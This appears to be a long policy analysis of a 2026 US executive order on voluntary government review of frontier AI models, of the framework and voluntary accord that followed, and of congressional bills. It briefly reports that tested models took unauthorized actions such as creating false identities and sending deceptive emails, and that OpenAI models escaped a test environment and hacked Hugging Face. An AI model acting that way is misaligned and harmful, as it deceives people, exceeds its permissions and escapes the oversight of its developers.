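Earlier that week three officials had briefed Sacks on the order: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Sacks told them he could live with it, according to one person who spoke to the Post, though he pushed for a shorter window. The senior official who spoke to Politico likewise said the White House had believed Sacks was generally happy with the text.

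The drafters evidently experienced the Thursday call as an ambush, and it does look like one, but his objections were not new. Earlier in May he had said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He thought "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. Someone with those views might tolerate a voluntary review when he expects it to go ahead, then oppose it when he sees a chance to stop it.

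### Other reasons Trump might have had

Trump may not have needed much persuading, if Axios' source was right that he hates regulation. In WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, published shortly before the June signing, aides described Trump himself as perhaps the biggest hurdle to reviving the order. His public explanation about China matched what Sacks had reportedly told him, but also what Trump had been saying about AI since returning to office.

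Trump's dislike of regulation cannot explain the timing, however, because he disliked it just as much on Wednesday, when the White House was sending out invitations. Something changed overnight, and the call from Sacks is the best-documented possible explanation.

Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all expected to send less senior people. Poor attendance could well have made Trump more willing to call off the ceremony, but it was no reason to change the text, and in June he signed without a ceremony.

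Divisions inside the White House help explain why one call had such an effect. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chief of Staff Wiles wanted the order, while Sacks had allies among the president's economic advisers. An official who spoke to Axios said of the quarrel, "It could be CEOs, or egos in general." A united staff could have answered Sacks before Trump spoke to reporters, but the officials responsible for the order learned of the call too late.

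### The companies were not on one side

Kelly's piece describes technology executives pushing back against a modest safeguard. Some did, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models that worried the government most, favored a voluntary review. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". According to the Post, the drafters had also taken extensive advice from the industry over several weeks.

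Three of Politico's sources said that industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day window to 14 days, but did not name the companies. A company could want a shorter window and still support the order as a whole. Several AI executives later told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share a model 90 days before its release. One of Politico's sources said that industry officials had also pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The May draft met that demand by having the NSA decide which models qualified.

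In an account relayed by TechCentral.ie, a senior White House official went further after the cancellation, saying that the review was not compulsory but that the administration had "a commitment from all of them" to comply. The official was defending the order and did not name the companies. If the claim is even roughly right, Sacks was speaking for one part of the industry, or for himself, and several large companies got an outcome they had not asked for.

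### Pressure from Trump's own supporters

Trump was also hearing from people who thought the order too weak. On May 18 Axios published a letter in which more than 60 of his allies asked him to require testing of the most powerful models. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Humans First, a conservative group critical of AI, organized the letter.

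The letter compares advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation. It lists dangers including biological weapons design, attacks on critical infrastructure and financial market manipulation, and calls for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies deploy such systems. Gizmodo describes the signers as urging Trump to sign the order. But clause 3(c) of the draft disclaimed the approval power they wanted, so his signature would have given them only a small part of what they asked for.

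A poll also found that most Republican voters supported federal checks on advanced AI. Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them on May 8–10 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported federal testing of advanced systems before release, and 81% thought the government should be able to delay a model that security experts judged a serious cyber or biological threat. The margin of error was 4 points.

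Some of the questions were slanted. One asked voters to choose between Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" and Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Bessent won by 71% to 12%, but almost anyone would have won with that line. In another question, 71% wanted the law to require independent testing, 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. None of these options described the May draft, under which government agencies would have tested models whose developers volunteered.

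Two later polls found similar support:

- On May 22, the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risk that AI could destroy humanity, released a poll of Republicans. According to Kahn, 79% favored government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models.
- On June 10–11, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters of all parties. The Star-Telegram reports that 68% supported a formal review before the most advanced models could be widely released, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory standards beat every alternative offered.

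All three sponsors want more oversight of AI, but the results are too lopsided for wording alone to explain them. Most Republican voters probably wanted more testing than Trump was prepared to sign. It's less clear that they cared enough to change his mind. He canceled the ceremony three days after the letter appeared, and the published accounts of how his aides revived the order do not mention the letter or any poll.

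### What changed in the June text

Trump signed the order on June 2, 12 days after the cancellation. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the same title and the same five sections as the leaked draft.

The substantive changes are in Section 3, on the review of models. Sections 1, 2, 4 and 5 contain only copy edits, such as changing "U.S. Tech Force" to "United States Tech Force". The directives on federal networks, the Treasury's clearinghouse, the hiring plan and the instruction to prosecutors all remain, with the same deadlines.

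| Part of Section 3 | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| 3(a): classified test and threshold | NSA director decides after consulting others | Unchanged |
| 3(b)(i): asking whether a model qualifies | Voluntary | Unchanged |
| 3(b)(ii): government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
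| 3(b)(iii): choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Unchanged |
| 3(c): bar on reading the section as a license | Included | Unchanged |

The Commerce change is minor, since NIST is already part of that department. It is still a little surprising, because WIRED reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had played a minimal role in the negotiations. He already had early access to new models through CAISI.

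The signed order cut the government's maximum from 90 days to 30, though both texts let a developer offer less. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, as the 90 days did in the May draft, although many reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), describe them as coming before public release.

### Who revived it

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives the fullest account of the revival, and it too relies on unnamed officials. Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to bring the order back. Officials worked through the weekend, and on Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night, and aides drafted the final language on Tuesday morning. Axios also reports that Trump, his staff and Sacks discussed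 the order on Monday, though on Tuesday morning some people in the industry thought negotiations were still going on.

Senior aides reportedly persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had been telling officials much the same, because their models kept getting more powerful. WIRED's sources said Trump finally felt there was enough "industry buy-in" for a 30-day window. Bessent had another reason to want the matter settled, because his plan to explore a similar framework with China had been waiting for a domestic policy.

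The revival was more likely than it looked from outside. Soon after the cancellation, a senior official told Politico, in remarks relayed by Raw Story, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed." The official thought that a few clauses might change, or that Trump might simply agree after another talk. Other officials were less confident. One told WIRED shortly before the signing that they were "back to the drawing board", but they changed very little in the end.

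### Rival claims of victory

On the day of the signing, according to NewsBusters, Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because it would let American labs take part without delaying new models. That would be true of a lab that normally spends a month testing a finished model before giving it to partners. Sacks gave no figures on how many labs do this.

Sacks may have had less to celebrate than he suggested. A source told Axios that he had secured three things: the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and an agreement to cover only advanced models. But the May draft, which Trump had refused to sign, was already voluntary and already had a threshold. Sacks may have stopped others from making the order stricter on those two points, but only the 30-day window improved on the draft from his point of view. His warnings that a voluntary program could become mandatory, or that a later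 president might abuse it, led to no change.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, made this point more sharply. He called the order a "minor win" for the industry and wrote in BGR's analysis that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay it but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". WIRED counted the signing as a victory for Wiles.

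People who wanted more oversight could claim a victory too. Transformer treated the signing as proof that even this administration had to regulate AI, and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute had predicted on May 22 that pressure on the government would only build. Republican Senator Jim Banks broadly supported the order. Three days after the signing, he asked the administration to also consider in its testing the danger that AI might learn to improve itself without human help (Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026)). But Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

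Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it imperfect but a step in the right direction. Londoño worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The order requires nothing of developers, which makes such broad praise easier to win.

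CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the same events as a win for Sacks. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams think the delay and the softer text confirm that technology executives have "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. They also doubt that the order will change what companies do, because most of the major developers already let CAISI test their models. If they are right, the May draft would have changed little either, so cutting its window is weak evidence of the executives' influence.

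### How much a 12-day veto proves

The veto supports part of Kelly's description. In one morning, Trump cancelled an order that several agencies had worked on for weeks, most likely because one well-connected investor telephoned him when he was already reluctant. Kahn counts Sacks among the Silicon Valley billionaires who backed Trump, so "whichever billionaire" fits him. But Sacks was also a presidential adviser whom officials had briefed on the draft, which Kelly's wording leaves out. The plural "powerful billionaires" is not well supported, since the most specific account of the timing puts the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg after the decision.

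Kelly also treated the cancellation as final, as most people did that week. It delayed the deadline for building the review process by 12 days, from July 20 to August 1, and the government lost up to 60 days of access to each model. These losses are significant, but a billionaire who controlled the policy would presumably have stopped the order from coming back, or at least got the 14 days that some companies wanted.

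Perhaps a different adviser spoke last. That would fit Frazier and Rozenshtein's version of Kelly's remark, which does not mention billionaires. But Sacks was on the line for Monday's meeting along with his opponents, and he praised the result the next day. A bargain explains this better than the order of the calls. Wiles and Bessent got their framework, Sacks got a shorter window, and Trump got an order he could defend as friendly to the industry.

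Kelly's broader worry about corporate influence holds up better after the June signing than his remark about the phone. If WIRED's sources are right, Trump signed only when he thought enough of the industry agreed. Some of those companies had wanted the order all along, so industry influence helped revive the review as well as delay it.

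## Did written rules make federal AI policy less improvised?

Kelly, Mowshowitz and the Lawfare writers thought the cancellation showed that the United States had no settled way of making AI policy. The June order gave agencies a written assignment and a deadline, and the White House says they met it. But the best-known federal interventions from June to the end of September did not go through the review the order created. Officials relied instead on a surprise letter, private requests and a voluntary pledge.

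On June 3, the day after the signing, Mowshowitz listed what he would watch to judge the order. Most of his questions were about how officials would use their discretion.

| Question | Answer by the end of September |
|---|---|
| How secret would the tests be? | Officials kept the test, the threshold and the review procedure from the public |
| Which models would count? | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but officials defined neither term |
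| Would reviews overrun 30 days? | Unknown; the restrictions in June fell outside the review process |
| Would the scope grow beyond hacking? | Possibly, because "national security risks" could include other dangers |
| Which agency would run the tests? | Several, with no single office in charge |

### June: a letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

On June 8, Trump sent national security agencies a memo pushing them to move faster on AI. He wanted deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection for frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Four days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

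The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, a user had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Before the launch, the company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers. In thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

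Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. But the government did not publish its evidence.

The letter had a legal basis, but a developer could not easily have foreseen it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access, even an employee working in the United States. Commerce cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent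 for using it to require a license for all foreigners worldwide.

Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A lawyer who checked the published rules on June 11 would probably have told Anthropic that foreign customers could use Fable. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

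There were published rules, but Commerce abandoned its own long-standing interpretation of them. The decision that took Fable off the market was sudden, though Lutnick, not Trump, signed the letter.

The government reopened access in stages. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He exempted no one from the requirement for Fable. Selected operators of critical infrastructure therefore regained the more powerful model before the public regained the one with stronger safeguards. The June order also gives trusted partners access first, so it may have influenced how officials thought about releases even when they acted under other laws.

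Commerce ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable the next day as part of an agreement, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The agreement was negotiated privately after a sudden decision had closed access.

OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 came entirely from private negotiation. The company told officials which partners would receive the model first. It described the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Mowshowitz had asked whether officials would keep deciding who got access to new models, and by the end of June they had done so for models from two companies.

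### The August framework

The White House announced on Monday, August 3, that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on it the next day. It is still unclear what the companies committed to. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the White House did not announce any agreements afterward.

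Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, so they knew more than smaller developers. Companies the White House did not invite had to rely on leaks. They could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a process they had not seen, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

#### Secrecy

The June order lets officials classify the hacking test and its threshold, but it does not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" the document. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the need to keep changing the framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

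National security is a good reason to hide the test questions but a weaker reason to hide how a company applies, who reviews the model and how the company can respond. Neil Chilson also thought officials might need to classify the benchmark but had "no good reason to hide how the program works". The need to change the process does not justify secrecy either, since officials could publish one version and revise it later.

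Samuel Hammond requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions like this one are public records. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, and Adam Thierer, who wants fewer rules, both objected to the secrecy. The group said a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it, and Thierer complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

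#### Which models count

To qualify, a model must be closed, meaning its developer does not publish it for download. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). People briefed on the framework said it did not clearly define the capabilities or the risks. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

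Mowshowitz had wanted to know how big an improvement would trigger a review. A "state-of-the-art" standard would help prevent the pile-up of reviews that Chilson feared, because most minor models would not qualify. But unlike a fixed threshold, it would rise as models improved, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos might qualify in 2026 but not a year later, even if hospitals and banks had not repaired the flaws it could exploit.

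The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and modify. It includes an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Early review might matter most for these models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

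Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He is probably right, since a Chinese lab has little reason to volunteer. But that reason does not explain why officials also exempted American open models.

Nvidia is one of the leading American developers of open models. Mitchell reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before the briefing. The timing alone does not show that he asked for the exemption. Officials told companies at the briefing that they might later include open models. According to Nolan, some developers who work with open models worried that the exemption would lead customers to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's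 approval.

#### The 30-day window

The framework keeps the 30-day maximum and encourages companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. In early August, it was too soon to tell whether officials would stick to the limit. The order also doesn't settle what happens if the agencies haven't finished within 30 days, or if they and the developer still disagree about the danger. The Brennan Center thinks a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

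One reported condition could make the review more burdensome than the order suggests. Axios reports that during those 30 days the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a lab might be unable to use its best model for its own research for up to a month, and Sacks's argument about speed would be stronger than it was against the May draft.

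But the condition may apply only to government employees handling the submitted copy. The order asks for protection against insiders, and the other reported conditions are ordinary security measures. Testers have good reason to be careful. The British AI Security Institute said that during its July evaluations, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

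#### Risks beyond hacking

The June order covers only hacking, but the "national security risks" in the framework could also include help with biological or chemical weapons. Because the term is undefined, outsiders cannot tell whether officials expanded the review or just described it loosely.

The framework also does little about models that have not reached the end of development. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and July 13. At least one of the models involved was unreleased. A review that begins when a developer volunteers a nearly finished model would probably have come too late. Mowshowitz had warned on June 3 that the order would not help with dangers from a lab's internal use of its models.

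#### Who runs the review

The order has the NSA director decide which models qualify, but various officials will carry out the review, according to Axios. Dividing the work might ease Mowshowitz's worry about the NSA's influence, but it also leaves no single office accountable for a slow or mistaken review.

Some of the agencies may also struggle to do the work. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knows the threats to banks, but the center thinks the department lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. Commerce had made the most drastic decision of the summer, but the order gives it only a consulting role in the classified testing.

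The framework settled a few things for the companies that saw it, including the maximum length of a review and how testers should protect a model. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already taking place, so it may mainly have written down existing practice. On June 4, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) had described the order's planned benchmark as a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. That could still prove correct if the secret threshold is good. But officials and a few large companies worked out the framework's terms in private, and it is not a published rule.

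### September: an attack on guardrails and a voluntary pledge

On September 14, Trump dismissed the idea of new guardrails and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that he did not want America to give up its edge over China. He had given much the same reason for not signing the May order. His comments left the June order and the framework unchanged, but they gave companies and officials reason to doubt how much he cared about either.

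The following week, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The June order may have helped make the agreement possible by giving Bessent the domestic policy he had been waiting for. Trump still said he did not want to cooperate much, because the United States was ahead.

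On the morning of September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. Later that day he met technology executives at the White House, signed a safety accord with them and issued an executive order.

The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law. The president's choice took the form of a published rule, but the rule covers what officials call the technology, not how developers test it.

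The accord deals with safety. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it after a run of disclosures about models that had gained access to outside computer systems during testing. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
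2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, so anyone can read it. It covers more dangers than the June order and applies from the training stage, so it could help prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It also includes Nvidia, whose open models the August framework exempts. But the accord provides for no government testing, and NPR reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

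Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company would face no legal penalty for breaking it. He expected the companies to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He also suggested a monitoring committee of about 10 people and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. He therefore announced the pledge before settling who would check whether companies kept it. Zuckerberg said the executives had drafted the principles, so this too was a private negotiation, although the public could read the result.

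The signers and their allies already disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's view has some support in the text, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump had rejected government limits that morning. That is compatible with the accord for now, because the accord leaves the limits to the companies, but the two would conflict if someone tried to turn the pledge into law.

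### The administration's case for working with companies

Vice President Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that the companies have their own reasons to be careful, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. His worry about China is also consistent with the preference for cooperation over regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the accord "sets forth expectations" and would have the industry's leaders provide oversight and transparency. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including room to make models safer.

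Events since June give this case some support. Commerce eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 after two weeks and dropped them all after 18 days. A formal regulation would probably have taken longer to write and to repeal. Companies can also find problems the government has missed, as Amazon's researchers may have done with Fable.

But Amazon's warning led to a worldwide shutdown with almost no notice. Anthropic's cooperation with the government before the launch did not protect the company or its customers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved.

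In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration could have moved partway toward such a process without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could have published a control in an existing holding category of its export rules once it had identified which technical features worried it. Every developer would then have known in advance what was likely to concern the government.

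## Could Congress provide steadier rules?

A later commerce secretary could withdraw a published export rule, but a law is harder to undo. Kelly, Mowshowitz and Rozenshtein all look to Congress, though for different things. Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a fund, Mowshowitz hoped the June order would become law, and Rozenshtein wants a defined process for shutting down a model.

### What a statute could settle

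A statute can direct companies as well as federal agencies. Congress could require developers to submit models for testing and fine those that refused, which would settle Ball and Frazier's doubts about whether a president can compel testing. It could also give CAISI a budget and write its mission into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer change it by announcement. Congress would still have to vote on the money each year unless it made the spending mandatory, as Kelly proposes for his fund.

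Unlike the June order, a statute would remain in force under a new president unless both houses voted to repeal it, normally with the president's signature. It could also limit officials by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons and letting a developer challenge a decision in court.

But passing a law does not guarantee steadier rules. The Fable shutdown, the most abrupt federal decision of the summer, rested partly on a 2018 act of Congress. A law makes policy steadier only if it clearly defines when and how officials may act.

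In September, Senate negotiators discussed a proposal that would have let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard known as a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts have long experience judging whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care, but very little with frontier models. Unless the law defined reasonable steps more precisely, the secretary would make the first judgments, and executives who now call the president would have good reason to call the secretary too.

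A very precise definition of a dangerous model, written into law in 2026, could be useless by 2028. Congress would probably have to give an agency some discretion to update the standards, and require it to publish its changes and defend them in court.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for people to comment on before its sponsors formally introduce it (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more members from each party joined them in releasing the 269-page text (Roll Call, 2026).

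Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*, describe its main provisions:

- Developers of frontier models would have to report to the government and submit to audits by outside parties.
- Whistleblowers would receive legal protection.
- Companies that broke key obligations could face civil penalties.
- Federal law would override certain state AI laws.

The draft also covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education and research, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) advised its clients that most companies that only use AI would have had no new duties under the draft's frontier rules.

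In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. The May draft lacked that protection because it depended only on Trump's approval, which he withdrew in a single morning.

On July 23 the six sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that coverage would depend on how much a company invests in AI research and development. A company could tell from its own accounts whether it was covered, whereas it cannot check a model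 against the NSA's classified threshold. But spending is a rough measure of danger, so a small developer that cheaply copied a strong model's abilities might escape the rules.

The bill would also cover problems that a review of nearly finished models would miss. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said incidents like that week's escape of an advanced model from its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress".

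### Cruz's change and the September stalemate

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, so he can keep a bill on AI developers from getting a vote. When he held a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said America needed to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). In June 2026, Transformer quoted him urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk". His change of position therefore mattered, but he and the House sponsors still needed a text that both chambers would accept.

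Congress also had little time. As of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). The White House had proposed a legislative blueprint in March, but by August no federal framework had left committee in either chamber. *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties responded coolly to the June draft and said they wanted something more robust.

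Pressure on lawmakers grew in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI stocks then fell worldwide after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The House was about to recess until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported on September 14 that a group of House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay it until members had passed safeguards. "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act," they wrote, while granting that people could differ over how to regulate AI.

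The question they set aside was holding Congress up. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In a letter published by ARI (2026), ARI, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and many other groups asked senators for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

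Trump's opposition made agreement even harder, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed out. Republicans had little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he might veto. By September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

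### The dispute over state laws

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents stricter state rules. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid a "patchwork" of 50 sets of rules. A developer normally releases one model nationwide, so conflicting state rules could force it to follow the strictest ones or withhold the model from some states. Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard".

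An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the few states that had acted were increasingly setting standards for the whole country. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The groups behind the September letter wanted Congress to set strong minimum standards, and feared that it would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

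Supporters and opponents of preempting state AI laws each have enough votes to make a bill hard to pass. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the June draft answered the White House's call for a federal standard, but the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft would not leave committee. Dropping preemption would lose votes too, because some members are reluctant to support a bill that does not limit regulation somewhere.

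A three-year freeze was an attempt at a compromise. If Congress had passed it in late 2026, it would have expired in late 2029, under the next president, and lawmakers would have had to argue about it again.

The Fable shutdown weakens the case for a ceiling. One national rule is easier to follow than several state rules if federal officials apply it consistently. But state laws are published and don't change when someone calls the president, so giving them up is riskier when federal policy is improvised. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal law also restrained federal officials. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan emphasized such restraints when presenting the FRONTIER Act.

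### The bill Anthropic wrote

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would restrain federal officials, but safety advocates thought it would restrain them far too much.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. Outside evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the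 result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act:

| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Qualifications of evaluators | Standards or licensing | Evaluators certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overrides them | Largely overrides them |
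| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Does not remove it | Removes it |
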